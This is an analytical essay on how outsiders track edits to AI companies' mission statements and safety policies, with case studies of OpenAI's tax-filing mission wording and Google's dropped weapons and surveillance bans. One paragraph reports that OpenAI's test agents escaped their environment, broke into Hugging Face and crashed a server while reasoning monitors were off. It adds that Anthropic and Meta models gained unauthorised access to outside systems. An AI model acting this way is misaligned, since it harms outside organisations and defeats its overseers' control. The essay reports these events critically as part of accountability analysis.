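# Tracking changes to AI labs' mission statements and principles as signs of drift

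## What outsiders track, and why an edit might or might not mean something

Companies that build advanced AI publish mission statements, principles and safety frameworks. A mission statement is a short account of what an organisation exists to do. Principles are a longer list of what a company says it will and will not do, and a safety framework is its policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. Journalists, scholars and watchdog groups keep old copies of these texts, compare them with the current ones, and treat the differences as possible signs of drift, which happens when an organisation's actual priorities gradually move away from those it first declared.

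Well-known cases include OpenAI's changing description of its mission in its US tax filings and Google's February 2025 removal of its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Tracking has also become more systematic. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and counted what changed between versions. Outside reviewers often judge such changes harshly. In July 2026, the panel behind the AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, accused four of them of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

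That may be right, but a changed document doesn't by itself show that the organisation has drifted. How strongly an edit suggests drift depends partly on which document changed.

### The documents and their legal force

The table runs roughly from the most legally binding text to the least, and describes the position of a typical US company.

| Text | Who can change it | Who must hear of the change |
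|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause: the part of a corporation's founding legal document that states what it is for | The board and, in a for-profit company, a shareholder vote | The state of incorporation, which keeps the amended document on file |
| Form 990: the public return that US tax-exempt organisations file each year, with a description of their mission | The organisation; an officer signs under penalty of perjury | The Internal Revenue Service and, through the public return, everyone else |
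| Safety framework | The developer | The EU's AI Office, if the developer has signed the EU code of practice; the public, if California's law covers the developer |
| Usage policy: rules on what customers may do with a product | The company | Customers, where the contract or consumer law requires notice |
| Web page of principles | The company, at any time | Nobody |

A purpose clause matters most in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, a for-profit company that the law requires to weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. A usage policy mainly binds the customer, so loosening it lets customers do more but may not change the company's own conduct. Even a web page of principles has some legal weight, because US regulators can pursue a company for deceiving consumers. This gives lawyers a reason to delete a promise that the company might fail to keep.

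Safety frameworks have become more important to track. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Signatories of the EU's code must now send each update to the AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers that materially modify a framework to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu points out that neither rule requires developers to list each change.

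One company can also have two such documents that differ in force. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy" and uses a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the second document much thinner because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding measures to them. A tracker therefore has to know which document a sentence came from before judging how much its deletion matters.

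### How the tracking works

Tracking changes requires dated copies, because a company's website normally shows only the current text. Most people use the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves web pages. Its captures come at irregular intervals, so they may show only that a sentence disappeared sometime between March and June. Automatic monitors can date changes more precisely. Open Terms Archive, a public project that records the terms of online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025. A law school clinic at Sciences Po started an earlier Open Terms Archive collection, which covered 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025. According to Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, the software keeps a raw snapshot of each page, filters out clutter such as tracking codes in links, and records a new version if the remaining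 text has changed. If the filter drops a paragraph by mistake, someone can recover it from the raw snapshot.

The date printed on a page is less reliable than the capture date of an archived copy. One archived copy of Anthropic's commitments page (Anthropic, 2024) reads "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", yet it describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a study of AI's effects on work that the company launched in February 2025.

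Outsiders then compare the versions using software that produces a redline, a marked-up copy showing every difference. A redline marks a moved comma as prominently as a deleted promise, so someone still has to pick out the material changes, those that alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what consequences follow. Version numbers don't reliably show where to look, since Zhu found developers replacing a file with changed text at the same web address and under the same label.

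A company may have moved a missing sentence to another document, so the tracker searches the company's other pages before calling the change a removal. Moving a promise can still weaken it, for example by taking it from a binding section to a list of recommendations, or from a policy with legal force to one without.

Then the tracker asks the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, does this for its AI Policy Watchtower, a public log of edits to AI companies' policies and of apparent breaches. The answers can help, but they also need checking. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark. According to Gallagher,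 a spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson then added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated mode had been running on the new model from the start.

The last comparison is between a company's words and its conduct. Tracking text alone can miss drift, because a company can drift without editing anything. In August 2025 xAI committed in a published framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

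Some researchers now measure conduct directly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeatedly tests which of more than 400 social issues OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refuse to write about. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, they report that the system can detect policy changes the companies never announced.

### Anthropic's missing commitments, March 2025

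In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies agreed to voluntary safety commitments with the Biden White House. Anthropic later listed them on a hub page on its website. At its launch, the hub detailed 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. In early March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that the White House commitments were gone. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the deleted material included promises to share information about AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Commitments on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery stayed up.

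When the company deleted its promise about discrimination, the timing made the edit look political. President Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and several technology companies were taking language about diversity off their websites.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the same thread on X. "This isn't a change in substance", he wrote, adding that the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix. A copy of the page that Anthropic dates to 28 August 2025 lists the White House commitments again, fourth of eight. Someone who looked only at the redline would have recorded the promise as abandoned while the company was still publicly affirming it.

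The episode does not fully clear Anthropic either. The entry came back after a public complaint, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have come back without one. Neither the deletion nor the restoration was evidence of whether Anthropic was sharing information on risks or researching bias. Anthropic has since made it somewhat easier to compare versions of the page by offering archived copies, one for each half-year since January 2025. These help outsiders spot slow changes, but an edit made in March and reversed in May could be missing from all of them.

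### From edit to drift

If the company confirms that it has removed the text from every page, a shift in priorities could explain the edit, but so could several other causes. Each would leave somewhat different evidence.

Legal cleanup tends to follow a new statute, a lawsuit or a corporate restructuring, and the deleted text often has a successor in some compliance document. If the company wanted a shorter page, the cuts should fall on all kinds of sentences, so brevity is a weaker explanation when it cuts its commitments to restraint much more than its boasts. A third possibility is that the company stopped keeping the promise some time ago and is now correcting the record. The edit then makes the page more accurate, but the drift is real and happened earlier, so a tracker who dates the change from the edit will get the order of events wrong.

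A company may also keep its goal but drop a promise that it thinks served that goal badly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". On this view, the promise was distorting the tests it relied on. Gallagher, who quotes Karnofsky's explanation, accepts that the pressure was real but draws the opposite lesson, that companies will discard voluntary commitments once they become burdensome. The two agree on what changed but disagree about whether a promise that is hard to keep should be dropped or made more binding, and comparing the texts can't settle that.

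How much an edit should change an observer's estimate that a company's priorities have shifted depends on how likely the edit is if they have shifted, divided by how likely it is if they have not. As an invented example, suppose priorities have shifted at 300 of 1,000 companies. Suppose also that 60% of those companies make a common edit, such as shortening their mission statement, and that 40% of the other companies do too. Then 180 companies that have shifted and 280 that have not make the edit, so an observer who sees it should raise the estimated chance of a shift from 30% to 180 out of 460, or about 39%.

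Now take a rarer edit, perhaps the deletion of one specific prohibition, which 30% of the shifted companies make and only 5% of the others. This gives 90 edits against 35, and the chance rises to 90 out of 125, or 72%. The same calculation in odds is shorter:

odds after the edit = odds before the edit × likelihood ratio

The starting odds that a company has shifted are 3 to 7. Multiplying the starting odds by 1.5 for the first edit gives about 0.64, a probability of 39%. Multiplying the starting odds by 6 for the second edit gives about 2.57, a probability of 72%. Shifted companies make the second edit only half as often as the first, but it is stronger evidence because companies that haven't shifted hardly ever make it.

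The absence of an edit is weak evidence that a company hasn't shifted. In the first example, 120 of the 540 companies that left their mission statement alone had shifted anyway. That is 22%, not far below the starting 30%. Edits from a single rewrite should also not count separately. Three independent edits, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the chance of a shift from 30% to about 59%, but if one editor made all three in an afternoon to save space, an observer learns little more from them than from the first alone.

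Nobody has measured these ratios for AI companies. The rival explanations matter because each raises the ratio's denominator. The tracker's checks, such as looking for moved text and asking the company, can rule some of them out.

### Evidence from companies in general

Research on large US companies gives some evidence on whether corporate wording carries any information, but two of the main studies suggest different answers.

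In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared each annual and quarterly report that US public companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same company's report from the same period a year earlier, and scored how similar the two were. They simulated an investor who bought shares in the companies that had changed their wording least and bet against those that had changed it most. This portfolio beat standard benchmarks by 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, or up to 7% a year. The figure was over 22% a year when they looked only at changes to the section on risk factors. Share prices did not react when the reports came out, and the losses came months later, when the bad news did.

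Their example is Baxter International, a maker of medical products. In its report for 2008, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" over an infusion pump called Colleague. In the next report, filed in February 2010, it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price did not move. Within about ten weeks, Baxter was recalling the pump under an agreement with US regulators, and its shares had fallen by more than 20%.

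In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales read the websites of the S&P 500 companies in 2011 and found that 85% advertised corporate values, with innovation on 80% of the sites and integrity on 70%. Advertised values had no detectable link with profitability, with stock market value relative to assets, or with how often the company faced class-action suits. The one exception was customer satisfaction, which was higher at companies that advertised integrity. In a separate set of survey data, companies performed better when their employees thought managers were honest and kept their word. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), found no correlation between the values on a company's website and those its employees perceived.

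The results are compatible because Cohen and colleagues studied changes, whereas Guiso and colleagues looked at companies' stated values at a single date. Guiso and colleagues therefore never tested whether a company that deletes "integrity" from its site differs from one that keeps it. When most companies advertise a value, removing it might distinguish a company even though listing it doesn't. Companies also have more reason to be truthful in reports than on their websites, where a false claim of integrity carries almost no risk. Shareholders sue companies that leave bad news out of a report, and Cohen and colleagues suggest this as one reason why 86% of the changes they found were negative in tone. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* notes that Volkswagen and Wells Fargo both listed ethics or integrity among their values before their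 scandals, though it adds that such statements still indicate what leaders consider important.

Most of what AI companies publish about their aims is closer in cost to the websites than to the annual reports. Safety frameworks have started to become more like the annual reports, but only slightly. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

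## OpenAI's mission in its tax filings, 2016 to 2024

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. The nonprofit's annual Form 990 filings give outsiders a series of dated mission statements going back to 2016.

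For *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the mission wording from OpenAI's tax filings for 2016 to 2024 into a repository that records successive edits to a file, so anyone can view each change as a redline. Willison notes that the wording has some legal weight because the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

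In the 2016 text, OpenAI's goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed | Words about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Original text | "safe AI technology" |
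| 2018, 2019 | Cut the sentence about building AI "as part of a larger community" and sharing plans openly | "safe AI technology" |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity"; "We think" became "OpenAI believes" | "safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | Advancing "digital intelligence" became building "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; helping the world build safe AI became a goal to "develop and responsibly deploy" it | "safe AI technology" |
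| 2022, 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" | "safely" and "safe AI technology" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None |

Press accounts got some of this wrong. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing. Gioino's own list shows six versions, which makes five changes, and "safely" appears only in the forms for 2022 and 2023, whereas the phrase about financial return had been there from the start. The 2024 form is still the first without "safe" or "safely", since every form up to 2023 mentioned "safe AI technology".

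The 2018 and 2021 edits have received much less attention, though they may be as informative about OpenAI's direction. Together, they changed the stated mission from helping a wider community build AI to building and deploying OpenAI's own. The 2021 edit followed a change in conduct, since OpenAI had already set up its for-profit arm and released its GPT-3 model. OpenAI gave a reason for the loss of openness in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Charter commits OpenAI to publishing research but warns that safety and security concerns may limit this.

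### Inside the 2024 form

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 17 November 2025, almost eleven months after the end of that tax year and about three weeks after the restructuring. Dating the edit by the tax year would place it before the restructuring, although OpenAI filed the new wording afterwards.

On the form, an organisation must state whether it has made significant changes to its governing documents since the last filing. OpenAI answered yes, but in the attached explanation it mentioned only its change of name, and it did not explain the new mission line anywhere on the form. A clerical error seems unlikely, since OpenAI says that an audit committee of independent directors approves the form and the whole board receives it before filing.

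The old wording still appears a few lines further down, in the account of the year's work. OpenAI says there that it formed a Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees the safety of its models, because of the importance of AI "that safely benefits humanity". The nonprofit also reports $7.6 million in grants, up from $2.6 million the year before, including at least $3 million for research on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. If OpenAI had decided to stop presenting itself as a safety-minded organisation, it would presumably have changed these passages too. It seems more likely that someone pasted an official sentence into the mission box and left the rest alone. Still, the passages describe 2024, and the grants are tiny compared with the value of the business, which investors now put at more than $500 billion.

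### The case that profit now comes first

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argues that the edits "explicitly signal that OpenAI is making its profits a higher priority" than safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). Ebrahim noticed that "safely" was missing while reading the form. Ebrahim bases this argument on the deletion of "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and on other developments at OpenAI. In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into the company on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it adopted a more conventional for-profit structure. Plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm that they attribute to its products. OpenAI has also disbanded its "mission alignment" team, according to the news outlet Platformer.

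Ebrahim concedes that OpenAI still mentions safety on its website, where it says its mission requires advancing "capability, safety, and positive impact" together.

The foundation holds a special class of shares that gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, so it kept much more control than its 26% stake suggests. Ebrahim therefore overstates the loss in writing that, by keeping a 26% stake, the board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

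The deleted phrase about money supports Ebrahim's argument better than the deleted "safely" does, because the rules on profit did change. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of its investment vehicles, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The directors of the new public benefit corporation must instead balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others, as the company's lawyers explained in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

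If this is drift, though, it started long before November 2025. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. Throughout that time, OpenAI still described its mission in its tax forms as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", so on this point the edit looks like a late correction.

### An older sentence

The sentence that replaced the old mission had already appeared in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which goes on to say that the company will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The same sentence is in the purpose clause of the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as amended in April 2020. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring,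 quotes the clause in defence of the nonprofit's charitable purpose. So OpenAI's critics had already been asking regulators to enforce the sentence that alarmed Ebrahim in 2025.

This makes legal cleanup a good explanation for the timing. Three weeks before Altman signed the form, OpenAI had made an agreement with California that defined its mission by reference to the articles. A tax return that stated a different mission would have been awkward. Gioino quotes OpenAI's own explanation, which is that it rephrased the mission and the words changed "to serve the same goal".

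Cleanup doesn't fully explain the changes. OpenAI could have copied the sentence from its articles into any form after April 2020, but it revised the longer text three times instead, adding "safely" in the third revision. The 2023 investment agreement also describes a mission of ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that the founders had adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, although the wording on the 2016 form is quite different. Elsewhere in the letter, they described the mission as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity".

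OpenAI seems to have treated these versions as interchangeable. That makes any one missing word weaker evidence of drift, because a company that rephrases its mission this freely will sometimes drop "safe" without meaning much by it. OpenAI also had several versions to choose from when it wrote its mission into a legal agreement, and it used one that doesn't mention safety.

### What OpenAI promised California

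The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, lists the commitments on which the state agreed not to object to the restructuring. Several of them concern the mission directly:

- The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, as codified in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation.
- The company must publish the Charter, which sets out the principles it will use to carry out the mission.
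- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's mission in writing, and must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before doing so.

OpenAI can therefore still reword its tax form, but it can no longer change the company's binding mission without first notifying a regulator. The rule on safety issues also forbids, on paper, the ranking of profit over safety that Ebrahim infers from the edit. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* confirms that the new company's certificate of incorporation contains both the mission and this rule.

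Ebrahim replies that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither mission mentions it. The objection has some merit, since a director allowed to consider only whether AGI benefits all of humanity could sincerely decide that releasing a risky model early would do so, perhaps by spreading the benefits sooner or keeping a less careful rival from getting ahead. A regulator who disagreed would have little text to cite. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* had proposed to remedy this by spelling out in the company's charter what it means to ensure that AGI is safe.

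The agreement relies on procedure instead. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, but the agreement does not specify when the committee must do so.

Ebrahim's reply is a good criticism of the agreement, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's priorities changed in 2025. The core sentence of the purpose clause had been the same since 2020. California's attorney general is responsible for enforcing the articles, not the tax form, so the word "safely" on a Form 990 gave the public very little protection.

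### What the committee and the company did

Evidence about conduct is thinner and more mixed. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the restructuring commitments one by one. The most encouraging evidence came from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say publicly when or why. The delays show that the committee has used its authority, but not whether it became stricter or more lenient after the mission line changed.

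The review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it had no chief executive. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreement required within a year. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, filled that seat on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

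The most serious evidence against OpenAI comes from July 2026, when the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The review rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions.

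That rating seems about right. The company made bad safety decisions, but no public evidence shows that directors weighed shareholders' interests in making them, or that the committee knew what was going on. According to the review, models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though OpenAI's case was the most serious. This kind of carelessness is therefore not limited to a company that has removed "safely" from its mission.

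OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams is closer to what Ebrahim had in mind. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists four teams that the company has dissolved: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Its heading places the closures after the change of mission, but the text below says they took place over roughly two years, so they began before the change. If the closures are a sign of drift, OpenAI's conduct again changed before its mission statement did.

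### The promise to help a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Keeping this promise would require a great sacrifice. The promise fits the one-sentence mission better than it fits the mission in the forms for 2021 to 2023, because OpenAI could help ensure that AGI benefits everyone by assisting another project, even though it would have failed at a mission to build AI itself.

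In April 2026 OpenAI published a newer list of five principles, the first of which is "democratization". OpenAI (2026) cites the list in its public policy agenda as its guide to building AI. The California agreement obliges the company to publish the Charter but does not mention this list. In September 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, but Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how the company now regards the promise and asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds. This is becoming a practical question because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

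Comparing versions of the Charter would not reveal any drift here, because OpenAI can leave the old promise in place and cite the newer list instead.

### More talk of safety

OpenAI's website articles mentioned safety much more often in 2023 and 2024, whereas one might expect fewer mentions if safety had become less important to the company. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. The paper describes a fivefold jump in safety vocabulary in 2023–2024, but its table shows a steeper rise, from 64 uses of "safe" and related words in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. "Ethics" and its variants appeared in only 16 of the articles.

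These are raw totals, so part of the rise may mean that OpenAI was publishing more. That can't explain all of it, since mentions of "alignment" fell from 57 to 40 over the same two years. Wilfley and colleagues think "safety" served as a technical and managerial vocabulary that crowded out broader ethical questions, and they don't read the increase as growing commitment. The articles they studied also stop four months before Altman signed the form with the new mission. The counts do show that one line on a tax form represents little of what a company says, and that OpenAI was talking about safety more than ever in the period when it began closing safety teams.

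### The next filing and the missing report

Gioino described the 2024 form as the last in which OpenAI claimed tax-exempt status, but the foundation is still a nonprofit and has filed again. The New York Times obtained the form for 2025 and reported on it on 1 December 2026. The passages in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cover the foundation's wealth and its $41 million in grants, but not the mission line. That line is a small test of the cleanup explanation, because it should now stay the same if OpenAI was bringing the form into agreement with its articles. It has stayed the same on the OpenAI Foundation's website.

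OpenAI must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had published no such report by the September 2026 review, and the first was due around the end of October. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, when the committee has used its powers, and how many people and how much money support its work.

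## Google's removed pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google wrote its list of forbidden uses of AI after a staff revolt. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help with targeting. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then said it would not renew the contract. Days later, as AP reported, Pichai published seven AI Principles along with four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

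- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm"
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to do so
- tools that collect or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything with a purpose that goes against "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

The pledges allowed some military work. In the same post, Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would "actively look for more ways" to help them.

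The bans also left Google a lot of discretion. It could proceed with something risky if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". The weapons ban depended on a technology's principal purpose or implementation, so it did not clearly cover a general-purpose tool that an army also uses to choose targets. The surveillance ban referred to "internationally accepted norms" that Google did not identify. In a 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles*, the four bans are unchanged, but a line below them reads "this list may evolve".

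Still, the list seems to have cost Google some business. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over its military work, writes that in 2018 the principles led the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract (Turner, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, 2026).

### The edit of 4 February 2025

Reporters could date the deletion to within five days. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck report that an Internet Archive copy from Thursday 30 January still had all four bans, which were gone by the following Tuesday. Bloomberg's reporters worked from screenshots of the old page (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025). Google left the old text online in Pichai's 2018 post and added a note directing readers to the new principles, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Quietly Lifts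 Ban on AI Use for Surveillance and Weapons*.

The new version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It does not rule out any use of AI or contain the words "weapons" and "surveillance". It keeps the test of weighing benefits against risks almost word for word. The old version banned technologies that contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new version instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" meant to align Google's AI with those principles and with "user goals, social responsibility".

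Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave Google's reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that the G7 and other bodies had since published common standards for it. They also pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

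The post never mentions the deleted list. The deletion was therefore a silent change, meaning a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify, even though Google announced the revision the same day. Three US senators pointed out the omission in a letter to Pichai (Office of Senator Markey, 2025) and asked why Google had removed the limits and whether it was developing anything that could be considered a weapon. When the Washington Post asked about weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions and referred the reporters to the post.

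Hassabis and Manyika noted that Google still had product policies and terms of use, with prohibitions such as "illegal use of our services". These rules don't replace the removed bans, because they restrict customers, and a ban on illegal use doesn't stop an army from using the services for any lawful purpose.

### From a ban to a procedure

Critics objected mainly to the loss of specific commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) describes a "clear and bold commitment" replaced by "an almost meaningless reference to human rights". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) criticizes Google for promising that its products will "align with" human rights without explaining how. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, wrote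 of "imprecise commitments" in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

The difference matters most when someone wants to show that Google has broken its word. An outsider who learned of a contract to build a weapon could have checked it against the 2018 list. The 2025 text requires oversight and due diligence, but Google can meet both requirements and still approve the weapon.

The critics are right about this, but they make the old list sound clearer than it was. Human Rights Watch concedes that nobody outside Google knew how far the company had followed it, but adds that employees could cite it when they objected to a project. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee who teaches at the University of California, San Diego, told the Washington Post that the US government had routinely broken the legal limits Google claimed to respect, and called the edit a reminder of "the emptiness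 of Google's promises". If so, the public lost little in February 2025, though the abandoned $10 billion bid suggests that it lost something.

People outside Google also defended the edit. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, said it "makes sense that Google has updated its policy to reflect the new reality". Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, told a conference for military veterans, "I'm very glad that Google has changed its stance" (Kowatek's *Andrew Ng is 'very glad' Google dropped its AI weapons pledge*). *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, in the newsletter of Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves, that AI is already changing military strategy, and that "refusing to engage with it doesn't make the risks go away".

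Maven gives that last point some support. Palantir took over the contract after Google let it expire, according to The Next Web, so Google's refusal didn't end the programme. But these are arguments for doing military work, much of which Google already allowed itself to do. They don't explain why a company that wants democracies to lead should also drop its ban on surveillance that violates international norms.

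Horowitz's remark suggests another defence, that deleting the ban would be honest because a page ruling out weapons work misleads the public once the company is moving towards it. Google's executives did not make this argument. Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" (Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). Ten weeks later, he told Perrigo (2025) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

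Hassabis is right that this test is in both versions. But the 2018 bans on weapons, surveillance and breaches of international law applied without any weighing. Turner answers that people commit to a principle in advance "so that you can't talk yourself out of it later", and that deciding case by case is not a principle. Turner describes what Google deleted more accurately than Hassabis does.

### Google's military work before and after

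- 2014: Google bought DeepMind. Hassabis said the following year that the terms of the sale ruled out any military or surveillance use of its technology.
- 2021: Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. They agreed not to deny their services to particular government bodies, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Google has said the work is not directed at sensitive military workloads.
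- December 2022: The Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for cloud work worth up to $9 billion.
- After October 2023: Google gave Israel's defence ministry and armed forces greater access to its AI tools, according to internal documents that the Washington Post obtained.
- 4 February 2025: Google deleted the four bans.
- Later in 2025: The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December, Google's Gemini models began to power GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, according to the newsletter Memorandum.
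- 11 February 2026: Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, a few weeks after submitting a proposal.
- March 2026: The Pentagon said that Google was introducing Gemini agents across its workforce of three million, starting on unclassified networks (Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026).
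- 27 April 2026: Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

So Google changed the wording after its general return to military customers, which was well under way by 2022. That work mostly fitted the letter of the old list, since the principal purpose of a cloud service is not to injure anyone. Nimbus shows that a company can change its practice substantially without changing its published principles. Google signed a contract that limited its power to turn away particular users while its page still ruled out certain uses.

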